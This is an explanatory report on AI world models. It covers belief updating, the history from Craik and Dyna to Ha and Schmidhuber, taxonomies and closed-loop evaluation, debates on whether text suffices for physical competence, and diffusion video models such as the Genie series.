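# World models and multimodal learning: how AI is gaining physical competence, and what that means for safety

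## What is a world model?

A world model is a learned model that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, usually in response to an action. "Learned" means that a program extracts regularities from data, such as video or records of past movements, while older programs followed rules that an engineer wrote by hand. The environment can be small. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* gives a range from a warehouse to a video game.

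Engineers use world models mainly to let a robot predict an action's results before taking it, and to stand in for the real world when training or testing another system. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, contrasts world models with the language models behind chatbots. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, whereas a world model predicts how a room may change if someone moves an object or opens a door.

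### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table and a household robot stands within reach. The image from the robot's camera is an *observation*, which is what the sensors report at one moment. The *state* is the set of facts that determine what happens next, including the cup's position, speed and weight, and how slippery the table is. A single image shows the position and little else, so much of the state is hidden from the robot. The state also persists when the camera turns away, which many video generators fail to capture. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a generated dog whose collar disappears as the dog runs behind a love seat.

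An *action* is whatever the robot does next, such as closing its hand around the cup or raising a palm at the table's edge. The robot can choose an action with a *policy*, a function that takes in observations, and often an instruction, and returns an action directly. This is similar to a person grabbing a falling cup without thinking. Or the robot can use a *planner*, a procedure that compares the predicted results of several candidate actions and picks the best. In the cup example, the planner would run the world model once for each candidate movement of the hand.

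Each prediction may cover only a tenth of a second, so the planner chains predictions into a *rollout*, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. An error in one prediction carries into the ones after it. If the model slightly overestimates friction, the rollout can show the cup stopping short of the edge when the real cup would slide over it.

### The loop in symbols

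Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has a standard notation for this situation: the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Write s for the hidden state, a for the action and o for the observation. Two probability rules then describe the environment:

- P(s′ | s, a), the transition model, is the probability that state s′ follows when the robot takes action a in state s.
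- O(o | s), the observation model, is the probability that the sensors report o when the state is s.

Since the robot never sees s, it keeps a *belief* b(s), which assigns a probability to every state that might be the true one. After each action and each new observation, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July, builds its account of the loop on this equation:

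b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the prediction. It combines where the action would lead from each state the cup might have been in, weighted by the old belief in that state. The factor O(o | s′) then corrects the prediction using the sensor readings, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose a cup at rest is equally likely to be full or empty, and a robot gives it a light push. A full cup stays put after such a push four times in five, and an empty one only one time in five. If the camera shows that the cup has not moved, the robot's belief that it is full rises from 50% to 80%.

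A world model is a learned approximation of P and O, or of as much of them as the task needs, since nobody can write down the true ones for a kitchen. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into estimating the state from past observations and actions, predicting how the state evolves, and producing different futures for different actions. It also requires persistence, meaning that an action must have a lasting effect on the state that constrains later predictions, and each new observation must revise that state. By this account, a convincing picture is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking for it by moving an object, leaving the scene, and returning to see whether the object is still where it was left.

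Predicting the result of an action is also harder than predicting what usually happens. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using notation from causal inference. P(o′ | h) is the probability of a future observation o′ given the history h, and P(o′ | h, do(a)) is its probability if something outside that history sets the action to a. In a collection of home videos, for example, people might nearly always catch a sliding cup. A model trained on those videos could correctly predict that cups near edges tend to survive, and still be no use to a robot that needs to know what happens if it does not reach out.

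### From Craik to 2018

The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by running a "small-scale model" of reality in the head, which lets an animal or a person try out alternatives before acting. In his example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it and sending one across. A model does not have to look like its object. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in a way that tracks the water level. Craik also recognized that a working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

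AI researchers first wrote such models by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts how Fikes and Nilsson in 1971 described each action by its preconditions and effects, so that planning became a search through possible changes of state. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. It also describes the later disappointment when handmade models could not handle more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on handmade models, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

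In 1990, Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a family of programs that learn a world model while using it. A Dyna program takes a real step, records the result in its world model, and then takes imaginary steps inside that model. It updates its policy after every step, real or imaginary. Sutton tested Dyna on a maze of six squares by nine, with a reward only at the goal. Without imaginary steps, the program learned just one more step of the route on each trip through the maze. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

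Dyna therefore used its world model to train a policy, which could then act without running a planner. This still matters because a machine's behaviour can come from a world model that is no longer running when it acts. Sutton also allowed for the model being wrong. His 1991 follow-up, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect". In the 1990 experiments, he closed the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 further steps, while a third earned almost no further reward during the 2,000 steps that Sutton measured.

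Sutton's programs could identify exactly which square they were in and store the whole maze as a table. A program working from camera images of a kitchen can do neither, so researchers use neural networks instead. A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function's outputs fit the examples. The network can then produce an output for an image that no table would have contained.

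*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) joined two neural networks to a small controller. The first network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, 32 in one experiment, from which it could rebuild an approximate frame. Each list is a point in *latent space*, the space of compact codes a network uses to represent its observations. The second network used the current code, the action and a running memory of earlier steps to predict a probability distribution over the next code. The controller, which had only 867 parameters, used the code and the memory to choose an action. Ha and Schmidhuber tested the design on a driving game and a shooting game, and in the shooting game the controller learned entirely from the model's predictions. They presented the work as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015, with forerunners in the 1980s.

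A good latent code for the sliding cup would keep the cup's position and speed and leave out the grain of the wood, but training does not guarantee this. A network that learns to rebuild images may use its few numbers to encode whatever covers the most pixels. The code in the shooting game did not reliably preserve even the number of monsters on the screen.

Ha and Schmidhuber's model learned only from images and actions. *Multimodal learning* trains a system on several kinds of data together, such as images, sound, text, force readings and records of movement, so that it can relate one kind to another. Each kind can provide information about the state that the others lack. A camera locates the cup, a sensor in the robot's fingertips measures its weight, and a sentence from the owner may be the only sign that the coffee in it is hot.

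### One name for several kinds of system

The term came into wider use after 2018. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, finds no universally accepted definition. Yu and colleagues count six kinds of research object that go by the name, including models for planning, video predictors, and generators of training data for other systems. They attribute part of this variety to the available data, since video is plentiful but recordings that show the results of alternative actions from the same starting point are scarce.

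Yu and colleagues also distinguish a narrow definition, under which a world model must predict the consequences of actions well enough to support decisions, from a broad one that includes any model that predicts or generates future states of the world. This report counts both as world models, so for any particular system it matters whether the model takes actions as an input. The term is also applied to language models. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that they already contain "a very good world model" that nobody quite understands, while Quanta Magazine reports evidence that they hold a mass of disconnected rules of thumb.

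Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, tried to impose some order in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts systems by which part of the POMDP loop they output:

- A *renderer* outputs observations. It would show the cup falling, and a human viewer would judge the result by eye.
- A *simulator* outputs state. It would give the cup's shape, position and motion in a form that another program can compute with.
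- A *planner* outputs actions. It would tell the robot's hand where to go.

Li rates renderers as the most mature commercially, but holds that nobody should trust their output to design a building or train a robot. She treats simulation as the bridge between the other two. That ranking suits her company, World Labs, whose Marble product generates 3D scenes along with the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs. World Labs has since announced on its *Research & Insights* page that it is joining the chip maker AMD. The ranking doesn't depend on her commercial interest, though, because a video in which the cup passes through the table top may look fine at a glance but would still mislead a robot trained on it.

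Li uses "simulator" and "planner" more broadly than the definitions above. Her simulators include conventional physics software, which engineers write by hand. Her planners include any system that outputs actions, even a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements and which this report calls a policy. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and leaves the choice of action to an agent.

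The Shanghai team's more basic objection is that Li's scheme sorts the outputs of an internal model but doesn't define the model itself. The same model could produce pixels, a list of state variables or a proposed action, depending on what a user requests. One therefore can't infer from the label "renderer" how a system represents a cup, or whether it represents one at all.

Li had already granted much of this. Her essay calls the three functions "projections of a single underlying understanding" and expects them to merge. The Shanghai article, which sorts models by whether they represent and predict the world as pixels or video, as latent codes, or as explicit 3D structure, calls the two schemes complementary. Li writes that a model able to render a cup from any angle "ought, in principle" to be able to simulate a push. Whether a given system has the shared understanding that both Li and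 the article describe has to be tested, because neither classification can establish it.

The Shanghai team's own definition also has a problem. They define a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources, and require it to handle every sensory modality. Taken literally, this would exclude Ha and Schmidhuber's model, which learned from images of two video games. Yu and colleagues credit that model with drawing attention to the term.

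### Testing predictions and testing actions

There are two ways to test a model of the sliding cup. In *open-loop evaluation*, the tester gives the model a recorded scene and compares its prediction with the recording, without anyone acting on the prediction. In *closed-loop evaluation*, a robot acts, observes how the environment responds, and acts again, and the tester counts how often the cup ends up safe. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) classifies 160 benchmarks along these lines. Of these, 113 score success in closed loop, 43 score predictions in open loop, and only 4 turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

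Some researchers also run a policy in a closed loop inside the world model, so that it responds to predicted observations instead of real ones. *Token-World* (2026) presents a world model for robot manipulation and reports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop test replays a fixed series of actions and compares the predicted scenes with the reference recording. The closed-loop test runs policies inside the model and compares their success rates with the reference rates.

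The two methods can give very different results, because in closed loop a small error changes the next observation, which changes the next action. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) gives an example from robot policies that don't involve a world model. Among policies of one design, the one that looked most robust to sensor errors in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop, even when its sensor readings were perfect. Across 16 such policies, the ranking by apparent robustness was nearly the reverse of the ranking by actual success rate. This pattern was noticed after the fact and in a single design, but it is reason enough not to accept an open-loop score as evidence that a machine can act.

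*Physical competence* here means reliable closed-loop action on real objects in places that the training data did not include. A robot does not demonstrate this competence by catching a cup once, or by catching it every time on the laboratory table where its developers collected their data. A new kitchen has different lighting, surfaces and cups, and researchers call such a difference between training and use *distribution shift*. A change of *embodiment*, the particular body, sensors and motors that a model controls, can cause similar problems. How reliable a robot must be depends on the harm a failure would do, so it must be more reliable with a kettle than with a cup.

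Li wrote in June 2026 that, by this standard, the distance between a compelling demonstration and a robot that works reliably in a kitchen "remains vast". A month later, Zhang and colleagues wrote in a brief that most robot demonstrations still consisted of short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories. They made an exception for some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots, which operate reliably within bounded domains. Li co-wrote the brief, so the two judgements are not independent.

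## Why might text alone not be enough for physical competence?

Language models have made much progress in keyboard work by training on text. Researchers give four main reasons to doubt that more text would bring similar progress in physical work. People often treat these reasons as a single argument, but they support different conclusions.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at both, so people see and move without effort and underestimate how much computation it takes. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

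Moravec's explanation, though not about text, suggests what text leaves out. People write about what they notice, and hardly anyone notices how their grip tightens when a wet cup begins to slip. Tran (2026) similarly says in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* that people know more about colour than they have written down.

Tran illustrates this with Mary, a scientist in a 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black and white, and Jackson held that she learns something new when she first sees colour. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Jackson's conclusion was about conscious experience, which a robot does not need in order to hold a cup. Mary also has all the physical facts by stipulation, whereas text omits many of them.

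The paradox generalizes from what engineers had found difficult by 1988. One of those difficulties was recognizing objects in photographs, which neural networks learned to do well in the 2010s, once they had millions of labelled images. In that case, at least, much of the obstacle was a shortage of suitable data.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the start-up AMI Labs, compares the amount of data in text and vision to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). He calculates the child's total by multiplying the optic nerve's rate of about one megabyte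 per second by the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, which gives about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, and he rounds this to 10¹⁴ (Economist Writing Every Day, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*).

These figures are uncertain. Notes by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, record an earlier version of the comparison in which the child received 50 times as much data as the text contained. That version assumed that the two eyes together delivered 20 megabytes per second and that the text came to only 10¹³ bytes, and LeCun has since changed those assumptions.

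A more basic objection is that a count of raw bytes does not measure useful information. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 60 megabytes and learns almost nothing, while the sentence "The kettle is hot" conveys a useful fact in 17 bytes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes video as dominated by changes in viewpoint, lighting, texture and background that are irrelevant to the task. LeCun's byte count includes this detail, though he would agree that much of it is not useful. His own design, JEPA, predicts abstract codes instead of pixels so that it can discard what no model could predict.

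According to Le's notes, LeCun answers that redundancy helps. In *self-supervised learning*, a program hides part of the data and trains a model to predict the hidden part from the rest. This works only if the parts are related. Successive frames of a falling cup are highly redundant, and the model needs to learn the regularity that connects them. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from the quantity of data to the kind of regularity the data contain.

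Children born blind learn to walk, carry and pour without any of the optic nerve's 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun points to their sense of touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. This supports the importance of the senses but makes the figure for vision less relevant. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about 60 million words by the age of five, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Children may need so much less language because their senses supply the rest. But evolution may also have given them a head start, or their brains may learn more from each example, and counting bytes can't distinguish between these explanations.

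### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li's argument is more about the kind of information in text than the amount. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she described spatial intelligence as what people use to park a car, catch a set of keys or pour coffee without looking. She called language models "wordsmiths in the dark", fluent but without experience of the space they write about. Reaching for a cup requires judging distances, angles and speeds, which ordinary descriptions of kitchens rarely include.

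Some evidence supports her view. Scientific American cites a benchmark presented in 2025 on which vision-language models, which take in both images and text, did little better than guessing at telling apart different paths of motion. These models had already trained on pictures, so adding images to text had not been enough. The result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

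Text can in principle describe geometry. For example, an engineer's text file of coordinates can specify the shape of a machine part exactly. Li's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what people have written down than as a claim about what text can express.

### Few recordings of actions and their results

A chatbot acts by writing, and the internet provides a vast archive of writing to learn from. Robots have no comparable archive of physical actions. A cooking video shows a hand tilting a jug, but not how hard the fingers press, which motor commands would produce the same movement in a different hand, or what would have happened if the cook had tilted the jug faster.

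*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by a team in Shanghai, estimates that the internet holds hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts. It says datasets of robot manipulation, first-person recordings and data from body-worn sensors are far smaller and less varied, and it does not expect robot deployments to produce manipulation data on the internet's scale in the foreseeable future. It proposes that models learn general physical regularities from video, then train on a small, carefully chosen set of robot recordings.

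Tran gives the example of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA-type model. After training on a large body of video, it needed only 62 hours of robot data before it could plan manipulation tasks with new objects and settings. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 reduces the need for labels in another way, by inferring from unlabelled video which action took place between consecutive frames.

More robots and better methods can ease the scarcity of action data, so this scarcity does not show that text or video could never be enough. It affects world models as much as policies, because without examples of actions and their results, a model has little basis for learning the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The advantage of a world model is that it can learn part of what it needs from video without recorded actions.

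### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals over several steps must have a model of its world, whatever the source of its knowledge. The agent's policy must encode an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Rodney Brooks had held that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal model of the world, but the theorem rules this out for such agents.

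The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules do not change over time, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. The error in the recovered probability P̂ then satisfies:

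|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The full cup from the previous section stays put after a light push with probability P = 0.8. If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error in its model's estimate of P is at most 6 percentage points. At depth 1,001, the error is below 2 points. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if the bound holds for long enough goals.

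Richens and colleagues recover P̂ by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues, so they don't need to ask it for a prediction or look inside its network. Suppose a robot must push the full cup 100 times, putting it back after each push. It can aim for the cup to stay put more than r times or at most r times, and its choice of action commits it to one option. The cup will probably stay put about 80 times, so a competent robot picks "more than 50" if r is 50 and "at most 90" if r is 90. As r rises, the choice switches at about 80, the median number of times the cup stays put, and dividing by 100 gives 0.8. A perfect agent switches exactly at the median, which leaves an error of about 1/n for n pushes. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late.

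The researchers also tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

An agent that looks only one step ahead needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If grabbing a sliding cup is more likely to work than blocking it, the agent grabs it, whether the odds are 90% against 20% or 51% against 50%. It does the same thing in both cases, so an observer can't work out the odds from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must reach its goal immediately after the first action, even a perfect policy sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

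The bound is also loose for rare events. Suppose a cup's handle snaps once in a thousand lifts. With δ at 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound allows an error nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the conditions without having learned that handles snap, which matters because many accidents are rare events.

The theorem requires only an implicit world model and does not favour any architecture. A policy that turns images directly into movements would satisfy it as fully as a planner with a separate world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows that a policy can contain an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They argue that developers have less reason to avoid building an explicit model, since they cannot avoid the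 problem of learning one. One could equally conclude that a sufficiently good policy makes a separate model unnecessary.

The theorem also doesn't show that text is insufficient. If an agent trained only on text met the theorem's conditions, it would have learned the transitions from text. The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment, but a household robot also has to cope with new kitchens. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

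### Maps inside language models

Experiments on the board game Othello are the best-known evidence that a model can learn about a world from symbols alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of moves, without any pictures of the board. The researchers then trained *probes*, small separate models that try to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover the positions of the discs. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's moves changed to match.

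*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that memorized moves cannot explain this, because Othello-GPT also played well in a test where it had no stored examples to look up. Later researchers found a simpler code than the original probes had suggested. The network records each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, instead of as black or white, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that this code generally becomes clearer from layer to layer in deeper models, and that it influences the moves. There is similar evidence for geography. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark in which a map of the world emerges from a language model's internal codes.

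A model can therefore learn a two-dimensional map from a one-dimensional sequence of symbols, which counts against any version of Li's argument that rests on the format of text. But a complete list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while an ordinary description of a kitchen doesn't contain enough information to work out how slippery the table is.

A successful probe also doesn't show by itself that a network has learned a property or uses it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained networks with random parameters passed the threshold its authors had previously used as a sign of learning. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the pendulum's energy from it almost perfectly. But when they replaced the encoded energy with that of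 a different swing, the prediction barely changed, so the network wasn't using that information for that task. Othello-GPT does use its internal board, because altering the board changes its moves.

Leading models no longer train on text alone. They also train on images, and some take in video. The added data addresses part of LeCun's and Li's complaint but does little about the scarcity of action data. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that it remained "a big open problem" to build a system that takes in a continuous stream of images, updates its understanding and acts accordingly. A language model can still help a robot without solving that problem, for example by writing code that calls the robot's existing movement routines.

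### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict where planets would go. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that explained the ellipses and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step from predicting orbits to finding the law behind them.

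The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using the same method that trains language models. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that a model accounts for all of the variation. The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's mechanics, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate.

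In a larger test, researchers trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

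The network was still a world model by the definition used here, since it predicted how its environment would change, but it lacked a compact law that it could apply to a new task. The result does not conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that pursue goals, because this network took no actions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in simpler worlds. In one, something moves left, moves right or stays put along a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog on lily pads. The networks did well with two positions and worse as the number rose to five. In Othello, networks that reconstructed the board wrongly often still had the right set of legal moves, as if they had kept only as much of the board as they needed. Their training still raised one network's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs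 from 75% to 96%.

The researchers also gave orbit data to three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the forces they inferred were poor. The test was small, and the models are now old. In an undated informal trial described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro disguised observations of a planet and its sun. It arrived at circular orbits around the sun but not elliptical ones. This was a single run with disguised data, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

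*From Kepler to Newton*, by Liu and colleagues, is the main reply to the orbit experiment. Presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, it traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, random at first. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances on which gravity depends.

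Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. A network that saw the last 100 positions still did not learn Newton's law. It encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network that saw only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's mechanics requires, encoded the force better than the dimensions, with an R² for force of about 0.999.

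This shows that an ordinary network can come close to Newton's law if its designers restrict its input. It doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because they tested whether a network would apply the law to a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues relied on probes. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because fitting many points makes it less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's.

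Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports generated trajectories whose energy fluctuated at least 7,500 times as much as it should have. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes six video generators that were trained further on simulated lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. The training rewarded accurate video and included no physical equations. Five of the six still reproduced the way real pendulums take about 7% longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10, although this effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos, as measured by squared displacement.

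These five models had two seconds of earlier motion as input. With only a single image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, just one reproduced the effect, and in another's output the lamp hung motionless in mid-air. That model could continue a swing correctly but could not predict the start of one from a still image. A robot needs both abilities if it opens a cupboard and finds a cup tipping forward.

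## How do models that generate future video work?

Many world models output their predictions as video. People can watch these predictions, and developers can train the models on the large supply of video online. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) sorted 163 papers by the technique they used to build world models. The largest group, 63 papers, used *diffusion*, which turns random noise into an image or clip in small steps. Only five used a JEPA design.

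### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a camera has just filmed a cup sliding towards the edge of a table, and an engineer wants to see what would happen if the robot's hand moved 10 centimetres to the left. A typical model works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the recent frames into latents.
2. The model adds the action, which may be a key press, a sentence or a movement of the hand.
3. It fills the space for the next frames with random numbers, or noise.
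4. A large neural network takes in the past latents, the action and the noise, and estimates how to change the noise into a plausible future. It repeats this over several passes.
5. A decoder turns the finished latents into frames.
6. The new latents join the record of the past, and the loop starts again with the next action.

The compression in step 1 reduces computation enough to make the method practical. In NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), each unit of latent code, or token, covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. Four frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels therefore shrink from 3.7 million pixels to about 900 tokens.

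*Flow matching* is a common way to train the network in step 4. The program takes a real clip, hides the next frames, and mixes their latents with noise:

x_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τx

It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_τ, τ, h, a) − (x − ε) ‖²

- x is the latent code of the true next frames, and ε is random noise of the same size.
- τ runs from 0, where x_τ is pure noise, to 1, where it is the clean code.
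- h is the history of past latents, and a is the action.
- v_θ is the network, with parameters θ. Its output is a "velocity", the direction and speed at which the mixture should change.
- x − ε is the correct velocity, since it leads straight from the noise to the true frames.
- ‖·‖² adds up the squared errors, and E averages them over many clips, noise samples and values of τ.

For example, a single latent number might have a true value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. A quarter of the way from the noise value to the true value, the mixture is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining three quarters adds 0.9, which gives the true value of 0.8.

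During a real prediction, x is unknown, so the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly adds a small step, Δ × v_θ(x_τ, τ, h, a). With Δ = 0.05, this takes 20 passes.

The network needs several passes because training with squared error teaches it to predict the average of all the futures that fit its input. If the cup is as likely to stop as to fall, one full step from pure noise would produce the average of the two, a blurry cup that has half fallen. After a few small steps, the mixture looks slightly more like one future than the other. The average then shifts towards that future, and later passes complete it, so the starting noise determines which future appears. Each clip is a single draw from the model's probabilities, so an engineer who wants to estimate the chance of a fall has to generate many. Even 100 clips would leave a standard error of about five percentage points if the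 chance were near 50%.

Older diffusion models usually train the network to predict the noise ε instead of the velocity. This makes little difference in principle, because the mixture and the noise together determine the clean code.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind model that runs this loop one frame at a time, with key presses and mouse movements as actions. The model also uses *classifier-free guidance*, which compares the network's output with and without the action and exaggerates the difference. This makes the controls more responsive, but the clips no longer exactly follow the probabilities the model learned, so they may overstate the effect of an action such as a push.

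Speed is another constraint. To generate video in real time at 24 frames a second, a model has about 42 milliseconds to complete all its passes for each frame. Developers can train a second network to reach a similar result in fewer passes, which is called *distillation*. Parker-Holder and colleagues could run a distilled Genie 2 in real time, but with lower picture quality.

### Actions from unlabelled video

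The loss above requires a record of the action a, which internet video lacks. The first Genie, which DeepMind presented in 2024, instead inferred *latent actions* from the video itself.

It did so with two networks. The first takes the earlier frames and the next frame, and encodes the change between them as one of eight codes. The second reconstructs the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen code. A choice among eight codes holds too little information to describe a whole picture, so training pushes the first network to use the codes for whatever the second cannot predict from the earlier frames. In a video of a platform game, that is mainly whether the player ran left, ran right or jumped. After training, a person can play the video like a game by choosing the codes in place of the first network.

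The codes have no names, so someone must try each one to find out what it does. They also record unpredictable change, whether or not it comes from a deliberate action. In a home video, a code might stand for a shaking camera or the movement of a cat's paw. The network that assigns the codes has the result as input, and nothing in the training stops it from using a code to mean "the cup falls" instead of "the hand stays still". A robot that picked such a code would be choosing an outcome it has no power to bring about.

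### Memory and drift

A model that generates video frame by frame has no list of the objects in a room. When the camera turns away from a cup and back again, the model has to recover the cup from earlier latents using *attention*, a calculation in which each new token draws information from the earlier tokens most relevant to it.

The computation grows quickly as videos get longer. At Cosmos 3's rate of compression, a minute of 720p video at 24 frames a second becomes about 324,000 tokens, and comparing each with every other takes about 100 billion comparisons. The first Genie reduced this number by alternating between two kinds of attention layer, one comparing tokens within a frame and the other comparing tokens at the same position in different frames. For the same video, a pair of these layers would need about 260 times fewer comparisons than one layer that compares every token with every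 other.

A model also has to track how things change while they are out of view, which takes more than remembering how they looked. If a tap was running when the camera turned away, the old frames show only the earlier water level in the sink, so the model has to infer the current one.

Errors also build up over a rollout, because the network usually trains on real past frames but must predict from its own output when in use. Adding noise during training, as Liu and colleagues did with planetary orbits, can make the network more tolerant of flawed input but doesn't eliminate the problem. Parker-Holder and colleagues published "outtakes" that include a clip in which a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

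### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

Genie 2 ran at 360p, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3*, and most of its published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported in *Genie 3* (August 2025) that the new model produced 720p video in real time at 24 frames a second and supported a few minutes of interaction. Its visual memory reached back about a minute. Users could also type in an event, such as a change in the weather, while exploring.

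Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. It is DeepMind's first real-time world model with sound, including dialogue, and the people it generates move more naturally. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives no resolution or frame rate.

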